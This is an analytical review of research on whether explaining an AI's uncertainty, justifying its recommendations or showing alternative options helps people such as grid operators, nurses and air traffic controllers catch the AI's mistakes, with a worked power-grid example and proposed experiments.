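In *Show me the evidence* (January 2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's uncertainty helps people more than explaining its verdict. They asked 208 lay participants to imagine that they had to publish assessments of eight factual claims. The language model Qwen2.5-14B had judged each claim true or false, and participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research. Everyone saw a certainty score and could open the two documents behind the verdict.

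One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model labeled this false with 31% certainty. One group read an explanation of the verdict, which said that the claim distorted a quotation about badly placed windmills. Another read an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed passages that raised or lowered the model's certainty. A third group got only the verdict and score, restated in a sentence.

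| Explanation | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

People who read about the uncertainty used the AI's verdict slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The type of explanation did not affect their confidence either. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory, which is understandable when one passage raises the model's certainty and the next lowers it.

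The documents may have mattered more than the explanations. About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and participants reported using them more often than any other source of information. An explanation of uncertainty might make more difference to operators who have no time to read the documents.

Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 47% of those with low scores. But the researchers had varied certainty separately from correctness, so verdicts with high scores were no more likely to be right. The experiment therefore can't show how much a well-calibrated score would help, but it suggests that people will act on a score without knowing whether it is reliable.

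Numbers need definitions as much as words do. A reader who sees "False, 31% certainty" might conclude that the claim has a 69% chance of being true. But the figure came from a measure of how evenly the model's probabilities were split between the two verdicts, and the model still gave "false" the higher probability.

### When uncertainty lowers confidence

Few studies of uncertainty involve people doing their own jobs. In October 2026, Rollwagen and colleagues reported one with 16 professionals at a hospital, including 12 ward managers or assistant ward managers and four registered nurses. The participants used forecasts of care demand and staff absences to work out when a ward would need more or fewer nurses.

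The participants saw one version of the forecasts that didn't show uncertainty and another that showed it as a shaded band around the forecast line. A short note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. A third version, which always came last, also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out. After each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was 5.00 without the bands, 3.94 with them and 4.44 with the bands and the past results. Only the difference between the first two averages was significant.

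Participants often misread the uncertainty bands. When Rollwagen and colleagues asked for the days with the most or least uncertainty, many people picked the days when the band was highest or lowest instead of widest or narrowest. Accuracy on these questions averaged 0.31 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 when people first saw the bands. Even people who understood the bands did not always know how to use them. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another would have planned extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

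This study tested charts, so it doesn't show that words would fail. A sentence such as "Between two and five nurses may be absent on Tuesday, so consider having one on call" would suggest a response and avoid the confusion between height and width. But the written note about the bands did not prevent the misreadings, so adding words to a confusing chart may not be enough.

It is hard to say whether the lower confidence was harmful, because participants gave only one confidence rating after each version, and it could have been about reading the screen correctly or about whether the ward would have enough nurses. Participants found the days that required action about as well with the bands (average score 0.94) as without them (0.96), so if they were rating how well they had read the screen, the bands made them doubt themselves for no reason. If they were rating whether the ward would have enough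 nurses, some doubt was appropriate, because the forecast might be wrong.

### How to tell a correction from a harm

Lowering people's confidence is a correction if it brings their confidence closer to how often they are right, and it is most useful if the drop occurs mainly where they are wrong. Suppose an operator reviews 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right. These include 45 of the 50 clear cases and 25 of the 50 doubtful ones. The table compares four ways the operator's confidence might vary across these cases. The penalty is the average number of points lost under the "proper" scoring rule described earlier, so lower is better.

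| Operator's confidence | Calibration error | Difference in confidence between right and wrong recommendations | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in every recommendation | 20 points | 0 points | 0.25 |
| 70% in every recommendation | 0 points | 0 points | 0.21 |
| 50% in every recommendation | 20 points | 0 points | 0.25 |
| 90% in clear cases, 50% in doubtful ones | 0 points | 19 points | 0.17 |

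An operator who doubts every recommendation does as badly as one who trusts them all. If a system gives 70% confidence for each of 100 recommendations and 30 are wrong, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the operator decide which ones to check. An operator with time to check 50 can expect to find 15 of the mistakes by picking at random, but might find 25 if they know which cases are doubtful and check those.

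In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) report that seeing an uncertainty score lowered people's confidence without usefully correcting it. They had 192 lay participants answer eight hard medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini, which answered about four of them correctly. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each of the model's answers. On a 1-to-5 scale, that group's confidence in its own answers was 0.19 points lower than the control group's when the AI was right and 0.20 points lower when it was wrong. The group's accuracy did not improve.

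More detailed uncertainty scores didn't solve the problem. People who saw scores for individual words agreed with the AI more often than the control group did. Those who saw scores for each step of its reasoning did fewer web searches and clicked on fewer links, perhaps because the display made them think the answers had already been checked. GPT-4o-mini's scores may have been too poor to help, since Villavicencio and colleagues chose the answers without considering how good the scores were.

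Hedging worked much better in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026). In this experiment, 210 people read messages from an AI that was placing puzzle pieces on instruction, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to have placed a piece correctly. With generic messages, the average rating was 77.6, and people gave right and wrong placements practically the same ratings. With hedged messages, the average fell to 56.1, and right placements received 27.7 points more than wrong ones. The lower ratings were also more realistic, since the AI had placed only 36% of the pieces in these puzzles correctly. In an exploratory "self-hedged" condition, the average was nearly as low, at 61.5, but right placements received only 8.8 points more than wrong ones.

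A control-room study should ask operators how likely each recommendation is to be the best option, and compare their answers for good and bad recommendations. It should ask separately how sure they are that the forecast is right and that the reply reports it accurately. Otherwise the study couldn't distinguish an operator who rightly distrusts the wind forecast from one who wrongly suspects that the reply misquotes it.

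The researchers would also have to find out whether operators should trust the forecasts. They can check a reply against the solver's output in seconds, but they can tell almost nothing from a single afternoon about whether 6% was right. If the true risk on such afternoons were 10%, they would need records from about 320 afternoons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

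## Explaining one recommendation or comparing several options

Even an operator who knows how uncertain the 6% is may accept option B when A would suit the line better. Suppose a hospital depends on the line, so an overload would really cost €900,000, while the software still assumes €500,000. A then has the lower expected cost, €49,000 against €56,000. The operator might read a justification of the recommendation: "B is the better option. It costs €38,000 less than A, and the extra risk is worth only €25,000." Or they might see both options and no recommendation:

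| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A | The chance of an overload is only 1%. | It costs €40,000. |
| B | It costs only €2,000. | The chance of an overload is 6%. |

The €25,000 in the justification depends on the software's assumption about the cost of an overload, and an operator who doesn't know this has little reason to object. With the table, which includes no assumed overload cost, the operator decides whether avoiding five percentage points of risk is worth €38,000. If an overload costs €900,000, avoiding that risk is worth €45,000.

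But an operator who has never put a price on an overload might learn more from a justification that included the break-even point of €760,000. If the 6% comes from a forecast that leaves out high winds, both forms of explanation will contain the same error.

### How GridOptions produces a set of plans

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, chose to show its operators several plans. The first version of its GridOptions tool suggests ways to switch connections at nine substations, and operators use it the evening before the day in question. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it generates the plans:

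1. The software calculates the load on every line for each configuration of the substations and each hour of the day, both with everything working and after any single failure.
2. It keeps configurations that stay within the limits, and prefers those that do so for many hours in a row.
3. It draws many random sets of weights for objectives such as low line loads and little switching. For each set, it finds the best few sequences of configurations. It also adds plans that keep one configuration all day.
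4. It groups the plans by the substations they involve, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group, it picks the best plan on each objective, the best on average and several with the least switching.
5. A more accurate simulator checks the remaining 20 to 30 plans.

Keeping several plans for each set of weights is useful because some compromises never come first. Option D (€24,000 and a 4% risk) is one of these, but at the current weights it comes second, just ahead of A. If a crew is working at one substation, the grouping in step 4 helps the operator turn to plans that don't involve that substation.

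For each plan and hour, GridOptions shows operators the highest line load, the number of substations to change and the number of switches left open in a table. Yellow and red mark loads above the warning thresholds. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe this as evidence for and against a range of options, but operators have to work out the arguments from the figures themselves. As *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* points out, information flows only from GridOptions to the operators, so they can't ask it why a plan is missing. It also could not yet compare these plans with paying power plants to change their output, which is only a possible extension.

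TenneT's first deployment used a fixed shortlist of plans, which the company planned to update perhaps once a month, and recalculated only the loads for each new day. Calculating 20 to 30 new plans every evening took too long, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. A familiar plan is quicker to check, but on an unusual day the best plan may not be on the list.

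*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who use the tool. They worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, with an average score of 90 out of 100. Nobody failed a task, though two operators needed help several times. Three operators then used the tool freely and rated its usability at 91.7 out of 100 and their workload at zero. Two of these three had been chosen because they did so well on the tasks.

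The operators can evidently use GridOptions, but the evaluation doesn't show whether it helps them reject a poor plan. The evaluation had no comparison group, and none of the test situations included a poor solution from the AI. Viebahn and colleagues suggest including such solutions as a next step.

### Controlled tests

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging test of evaluative AI. In the main experiment, 302 lay participants judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was right about six of them.

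The researchers calculated how strongly each feature *x* of a house supported each possible answer *h*:

weight of evidence = log [P(x given h) / P(x given not h)]

If 40% of expensive houses but 20% of the others are in a certain neighbourhood, then being in that neighbourhood doubles the odds that a house is expensive, and the weight of this evidence is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. One of three groups saw the AI's answer and the evidence for and against it. The second saw the same evidence but not which answer it referred to. The third saw the evidence on all three possible answers but no recommendation.

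| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Penalty for inaccurate probabilities (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence on all the answers followed far fewer of the AI's mistakes than those who saw a recommendation, and took no longer, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. The AI would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time for the gains to outweigh the losses, even if every mistake they avoided had become a right answer. Few grid companies would buy software with forecasts that bad, but software with perfect forecasts could still recommend the wrong option that often if its €500,000 figure doesn't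 suit many of the lines.

Hiding the recommendation may account for most of the drop in how often people followed the AI's mistakes, since both groups without a recommendation followed about the same share of them. Showing evidence on every answer seems mainly to have helped people recognise when the AI was right. No group saw both a recommendation and evidence on every answer, the combination a grid company might most like to offer.

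In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence about every possible answer used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when it was evenly balanced. But for one house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and strong evidence counted against "high". Everyone in that group chose "medium", although the correct answer was "high".

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* reports a less favourable result. 375 lay participants in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, and could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. The penalty for inaccuracy was 0.200 for participants without help, 0.173 for those who saw only the AI's estimate, and 0.230 for those who could open evidence for and against. These differences could be due to chance, especially with four estimates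 per person. Participants who could open the evidence took 52 seconds per estimate, significantly longer than the 41 seconds taken by those who saw only the AI's estimate.

One of several differences between the two experiments may be especially relevant to designers. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, while participants in the German experiment had to click to see it, and only 57 of 91 opened both sides every time. A separate group that saw the same evidence without clicking had a penalty of 0.185. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is a reason not to hide the case against an option behind a button or show it only if the operator asks.

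Conversational versions have even less support. Ermellino and colleagues tested their system, EADS, on 50 graduates, who each read a document and ten ready-made exchanges with the system before choosing the document's topic. 88% correctly chose atheism, and about two-thirds gave the system one of the top two of four ratings for helping people make decisions. But there was no comparison group, and participants didn't ask their own questions, so the study can't show whether the conversation or the evidence helped. A conventional classifier recognised 91% of the test documents on atheism. The loan study by He and colleagues did have comparison groups, and its evaluative chat produced no significant gain.

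*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents software that uses an image to give evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. Its effect on decisions is still unknown, since the German study lists it among the tools that nobody had tested on users.

All these experiments asked questions with one correct answer for everyone, such as the price of a house. Choosing between A and B is different because the right answer depends on how bad an overload would be. The robot experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues comes closest to testing this kind of choice. People who saw alternative routes were much better at rejecting unsuitable ones. Both groups saw the robot's recommendation throughout, so people may be able to benefit from a comparison even when a recommendation is shown.

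### When checking is cheaper than trusting

Both forms may fail if checking the recommendation takes too much effort. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the recommendation, whether or not it describes how the AI reached its answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. But if an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that influenced it most, nobody can tell from the list whether the prediction is right.

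Fok and Weld compiled results on 29 decision tasks from earlier research and looked for those where people working with an AI did better than either could alone. This happened in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which may have influenced their judgment of borderline cases.

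Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea in five maze experiments with 731 participants in total. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they would gain from it. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, because checking the AI's path was much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand or the reward for a correct answer was higher. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on those for difficult mazes.

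This could explain why so many other explanations failed. If people have to read a whole passage to check an AI's answer about it, they might as well answer the question without the AI.

In the grid example, accepting B when an overload would cost €900,000 raises the expected cost by €7,000. If one recommendation in ten is wrong by that much, checking them all saves an average of €700 per recommendation, far more than a few minutes of an operator's time costs. But the savings go to the company, not to the operator who does the checking. The maze experiments suggest that operators will check more if the company rewards them for finding poor recommendations or makes checking easier.

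Showing several options is not always better than explaining one. A single break-even point takes less effort to check than a table of 30 plans over 24 hours. But alternatives can expose a bad recommendation in a way that a justification can't, because the operator only needs to find one option that suits them better. Confirming that the recommended option is the best choice is harder, since a better one could be missing from the table.

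### Making people decide first

Designers can also make people think before they see what the AI recommends. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. According to Le and colleagues, the designs included having people decide first, then letting them revise their answer, making them wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and showing the AI's answer only on request.

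These measures significantly reduced over-reliance compared with only explaining the recommendations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also followed fewer of the AI's correct answers, and according to the German study, performance did not improve overall. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose among designs by asking its operators might reject the most effective one. Le and colleagues cite research in which people decided faster and felt more confident when they saw the AI's recommendation first. A 30-second delay hardly matters to someone planning for tomorrow, but it takes up a sixth of the time when an operator has three minutes to respond to an alarm.

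A control room could use a milder version. Before showing the recommendation, the software could ask, "Roughly what would an overload on this line cost?" An operator who answered €900,000 would read that A is the better option at that figure, although the standard assumption favours B. Answering would take a few seconds, and the question would target the mistake in the example. It would not help with a bad forecast, and operators who had to answer it every evening might start typing €500,000 without thinking.

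### Objections to showing several options

Comparing options takes time and effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. The experiments differ on how much extra time comparing takes, but none involved more than three possible answers. TenneT's worry about overloading its operators is probably a better guide to what would happen with 30 plans.

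Another objection is that whoever selects the options to compare influences which one the operator chooses. An operator who wrongly chooses B because the options included D but not A may feel more certain of that choice than if the software had recommended only B.

*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) shows how many trade-offs a set of options can leave out. The study used TenneT's data for one very congested day and four objectives: line loads, the number of switches open at once, the number of changes during the day and the hours spent away from the normal configuration. An exact method found 83 distinct Pareto-optimal trade-offs. A common kind of heuristic search, which builds new plans from the best ones so far, found nine of them.

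None of the heuristic's plans avoided overloads, but the exact method found one that did, with only a single change during the day. An operator who saw only the heuristic's plans would have concluded that switching alone could not solve the problem. This was not a test of GridOptions, which searches differently. The exact method took less than three minutes once the loads were calculated, so grid companies may not have to accept an incomplete set of plans. Even the set of 83 plans is complete only for those four objectives and that day's forecast.

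Operators can narrow down 83 plans in stages instead of comparing them all at once. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest first finding the plans that avoid overloads, then choosing among those by the amount of switching and the other objectives. Operators can also help designers remove plans that nobody would use. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026), an operator looked at proposed configurations and answered the question "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The researchers turned the answers into rules for the software.

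Operators using GridOptions can wait about an hour for results, but some decisions leave no time to compare options. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* therefore proposes that operators and AI collaborate differently depending on the time available. Operators might compare several plans in the evening and agree on what would make them switch from one to another. If an alarm sounded the next day, the software could recommend a single plan they already understood.

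### An experiment to separate the two approaches

The experiments so far often changed several things at once. A better one would give every participant a stated cost for an overload, as Sukkerd and colleagues did with their priorities, and divide them into four groups:

| | Recommendation shown | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Information on one option** | B, with a justification | B's price and risk, as one possible plan |
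| **Information on all options** | B, with a table of A, B and D | The table alone |

A fifth group would get the recommendation and its break-even points. The recommended option should suit the stated cost in some cases and not in others. Some cases should contain a forecast that participants could recognise as wrong, and some should leave the best option out of the table. Everyone would do half the cases with a three-minute limit and half without.

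The researchers should report how often people accept unsuitable recommendations and reject suitable ones, and estimate the total harm these mistakes would cause. If the differences are as large as those Le and colleagues found, about 18 people per group would be enough to detect the drop in agreement with wrong answers. Detecting the increase in rejected correct answers would take about 135 per group, so a small study could easily detect the benefit and miss the harm.

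If people with the table did equally well with and without a recommendation, a grid company could keep recommending an option as long as it showed the alternatives. If they did better without one, the recommendation itself would be the problem. If the fifth group did best, particularly under time pressure, operators would benefit more from knowing when to reject B than from a longer list of options.

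## Whether the findings hold for trained operators at work

Most participants in the experiments so far had never run a grid, a railway or a hospital ward. The few studies of professionals examined whether TenneT's operators could use GridOptions, whether ward managers could read uncertainty bands and whether factory managers could find the right figures. None tested whether the professionals knew what they would gain and lose by following a recommendation.

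### How operators differ from paid participants

Operators know things that researchers can't teach lay participants in a ten-minute briefing, such as which lines supply a hospital, so explanations may help operators less than they help lay people. But this knowledge doesn't include the software's assumptions, such as the €500,000 for an overload.

Responsibility could change the results in either direction. An operator who may have to account for a blackout has more reason to check carefully than the participants in the loan study by He and colleagues, who earned five pence for each correct decision. However, an operator who accepts B and gets an overload can point to the recommendation, an excuse they wouldn't have if they had overridden the software, so some might accept B despite their doubts.

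Time pressure probably makes explanations less useful, especially conversational ones. People who used the GPT-4 chat in the loan study took about six minutes per applicant, including the questionnaires. An operator responding to an alarm may not have that long.

Repeated use should narrow the gap between a chatbot and a dashboard, because operators learn where everything is. It may also make them less watchful. If the software makes one serious mistake in 50 recommendations, an operator who gets one recommendation every evening will encounter a mistake about every seven weeks, whereas the AI in the loan study was wrong about three applicants in ten. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes this as the automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice a problem and step in effectively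 as automation becomes more reliable.

Operators also remember the software's past errors. Someone who saw it underestimate the wind twice last winter has good reason to doubt the 6% on a windy day, and should be better than a newcomer at standing by a correct judgement. But the same memory could make them reject sound recommendations for months. They also learn little from experience about the €500,000, because an afternoon without an overload doesn't show what an overload would have cost.

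Operators' knowledge and memory probably make them harder to mislead than lay participants, while haste and routine make them easier. It is hard to guess which effect is larger, so studies that put people in something like an operator's job are especially valuable.

### What an automated agent intends, why, and what it expects

Research on agent transparency asks how much an automated system should show the person supervising it. Many of these studies use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It has three levels, which for option B might look like this:

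- **What the agent intends:** "I plan to switch connections at the substation tomorrow afternoon."
- **Why:** "The line is close to its limit, and this is the cheapest way to relieve it."
- **What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is:** "There is a 6% chance of an overload, and the wind forecast is unsettled."

The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) defines these as perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next.

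An agent could provide all three levels without mentioning option A or the €760,000 threshold at which A becomes the better choice. To understand a trade-off, the operator also needs to know about the plan the agent rejected.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known experiment in which people did see an alternative. Participants commanded a group of unmanned vehicles, and for every mission an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions, much like recommending B without knowing about the hospital.

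Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as transparency increased, without taking longer or having a higher workload. This is encouraging because the researchers tested people on the kind of mistake that operators are there to catch. But the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, so the result may not hold for operators whose software has been right every evening for a month.

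### Stopping the task to ask questions

Researchers often measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While the operator works in a simulator, they freeze it without warning, blank the screens, and ask the operator about the situation before resuming. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation. In a power grid simulation, they might ask which line has the highest load, why the software recommends switching connections at the substation, and how high the load will be in an hour.

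Testing operators with blank screens reveals which of them wrongly believe they are following events. But it also tests memory, so an operator who sensibly looks up the load when needed may score low.

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a common alternative to SAGAT, people rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment on missions with helicopters and drones that used both methods. Greater transparency improved the answers to the SAGAT questions but not the self-ratings. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

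*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment that also used SAGAT-style questions. People watched for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each person used four displays, which added information step by step. They understood the robot's reasons better, and were better at predicting what it would do next, when the display showed its predictions as well as its reasons. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit.

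The effects were modest, since the display accounted for about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot's reasons. Still, the finding suggests that "B, because it is cheapest" may be easier to understand when followed by what the software expects to happen.

### Who took part in the transparency studies

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments, each with 10 to 176 participants. All compared less information with more, so they can't show whether words work better than a table with the same content. Three experiments in which people judged an agent's proposals found that transparency made their decisions more accurate. Nine experiments measured situation awareness, with mixed results. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload.

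Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise, typically students or local residents. The review counts four as having used experts, but two of these used car drivers. Only two experiments therefore tested people with professional training for the job, one with licensed nuclear operators and one with airline pilots. Students still often stand in for operators. In an experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates chose the best unmanned vehicle for each of 150 missions, for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars.

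The nuclear operators took part in three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson. In one, the automation reported what equipment had failed and why, in words as well as on screen. Operators rated their situation awareness higher with this report than with a verbal report of only what had failed, or with no verbal report. This is some of the most direct evidence that trained operators value a reason in words, but it comes from self-ratings.

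In another of the three, an automated agent started up a whole plant, and extra displays showed what it was doing and had done. With these displays, the operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information than without them, possibly because they were watching the agent instead. Similarly, a grid operator who spends five minutes questioning an assistant about B might miss that another line is nearing its limit.

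In a later experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. The display's design drew on observations and interviews with 11 navigators and workshops with five, so the display probably showed information that navigators use. The experiment is good evidence that professionals can benefit from seeing an agent's reasoning, but the navigators had to interpret what a ship would do and did not weigh one objective against another.

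### What air traffic controllers want explained

Trained operators may not want explanations. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which air traffic controllers preferred software that gave none. In a third project, MAHALO, controllers received advice in three forms: a course change alone, a course change with a diagram of the possible solutions, or a course change with the diagram and a table of what the automation was doing and why. The results depended on how closely the advice matched a controller's own way of working, but not on the amount of explanation.

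To find out what controllers would want, Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI had detected two aircraft on conflicting paths. It advised turning one and changing the altitude of the other. For each of 11 purposes, they said whether they would need an explanation. Some of the answers were:

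| Purpose | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| Weighing the effect on traffic in another sector | 4 of 8 |
| Following advice they already agree with | 1 of 8, on request |

The controllers wanted explanations most when they had to account for a decision afterwards, yet they tended to rank reports and supervisors as the least important of the 11 purposes for an explanation. Only half wanted an explanation when they had to weigh one objective against another, which is when explaining a trade-off should be most useful. Some said they had no time to study the AI's reasons, or that they didn't need them once they had rejected the advice.

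It makes sense for operators not to ask for an explanation of advice they agree with, but this can leave a mistake unnoticed. If the software doesn't account for the hospital and the operator forgets it too, the operator will agree with the recommendation of B and won't ask why. A system that gives the break-even point only on request would then not show it when the operator most needs it. It would be safer to print "A is better if an overload costs more than €760,000" under every recommendation of B. The sentence takes a few seconds to read and could be copied directly into the report.

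One controller suggested a "Why?" button that would show text or highlight the relevant aircraft, and another said that keywords would be enough during live operations. The controllers preferred more detail for reviews afterwards, so a chatbot that gives long answers to every question would suit those reviews better than live operations.

In these answers, the controllers were predicting what they would want. They saw no explanations, and nobody tested whether an explanation would have improved their decisions or understanding.

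### Nurses, clinicians and students

In two clinical studies, people with relevant training used a conversational system. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that combines charts with a chatbot. The 30 participants included 23 nurses and two physicians, and 21 of the 30 had specialised training in diabetes care.

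All but one participant said the chatbot helped them explore and understand the tool's explanations. Participants rated understandability at 3.77 on average for the opening task, in which they assessed two patients, and 4.05 for the chatbot task. Their trust rose from 3.37 to 3.88.

The rise in understandability is weak evidence that conversation helped. No group used the same charts without the chatbot, and the opening task already included some chatbot questions. The chatbot task came last, when people knew the tool better, and its questionnaire came from a different source. The researchers also excluded people who asked far fewer questions than others, which may have removed some who found the chatbot least useful.

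The study also did not establish whether the extra trust was deserved. The underlying model was right about 73% of patients in its test data, so a nurse who trusted every prediction would be wrong about more than one patient in four. Samimi and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot helped people recognise which predictions to doubt, and they measured understanding only by asking people to rate it.

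The participants had the right profession but came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and the patients were records in a public data set. The study therefore adds domain knowledge but not the responsibility, time pressure or months of use of real work. Two participants thought that clinicians might stop needing the chatbot once they knew the charts from repeated use.

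Barbu and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in October 2026. Their participants used both the Explainability Assistant and a dashboard with the same heart-disease model and explanation methods. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct. The remaining five ranged from students to practising clinicians.

Using the assistant, four of the five participants correctly identified the feature that had contributed most to one patient's prediction. When they used the dashboard and were asked about a different patient, all five named the feature that mattered most across patients in general. The dashboard showed both rankings in neighbouring panels, and two participants said they didn't know which to use. A chatbot that replies only about the patient in question avoids this confusion. An operator could similarly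 mistake the average risk of switching at a substation for tomorrow's risk.

The assistant also caused confusion about which model made the predictions. When asked to describe that model, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation. The predictions came from a decision tree, a simple model that sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions. In a control room, an operator with this misconception might trust the 6% because the chatbot had written good emails for them, or dismiss it because chatbots make things up. Neither would be a good reason, since the figure comes from a forecast and not from the chatbot.

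Participants generally found the assistant easier to use and understand than the other interface, but typically trusted the two equally. The participant with the most clinical experience gave both interfaces the same ratings throughout. All three participants interviewed afterwards wanted a single tool that combined the two.

### What samples of five, eight or 30 can show

A test with a handful of participants can reveal a problem. If 30% of users would misread a display, a test with five people has an 83% chance of including at least one who does. If only 5% would, the chance falls to 23%. One person mistaking the chatbot for the forecast is enough reason to label the two more clearly.

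Five people are too few to show how common the problem is. One case in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Five people are also too few to establish that one interface is better. Even if all five had done better with the assistant, the p-value would have been 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the actual result, four did better and one did equally badly with both, which gives a p-value of about 0.13.

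The eight controllers' answers support a somewhat stronger conclusion, because they differed sharply between some purposes. Seven more controllers wanted explanations for reports than for advice they agreed with, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016). However, these were two of the most extreme results among 11 purposes, so the true difference may be smaller.

With 30 people, sample size is no longer the main difficulty. If 29 of 30 say a chatbot helped, the proportion among similar users is probably above 80%. But even if 3,000 nurses gave the same rating, it would not show what they had understood.

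Grid companies may be able to test everyone who uses a tool. All eight senior operators who use GridOptions tested it, so TenneT did not have to generalise from a sample. It could learn much more by giving each operator more decisions. If each judged 40 recommendations, ten of them bad, there would be 80 decisions about bad recommendations. If the operators accepted half of these, the margin of error on the acceptance rate would be about 11 percentage points, or somewhat more if some operators were much more trusting than others. The result would apply to TenneT's control room but not necessarily to others.

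### Tests planned for grids, railways and air traffic

Large European trials could eventually provide better evidence. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project running from October 2023 to March 2027, develops AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include TenneT and the French grid company RTE. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the European Commission's research website, CORDIS, covers the year to September 2025. It reports that the project has upgraded open-source simulators for all three fields and developed "what-if" tools to help operators understand the AI, along with an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios.

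In early 2026, the project's coordinator, Ricardo Bessa, described software that warns operators of risks and suggests actions they can adopt (Bessa, in *AINETUS*). The partners planned to bring the software's components together at RTE that April. Neither document includes results from operators. The progress report mentions protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience, but no test of whether operators understand what they give up by accepting a suggestion.

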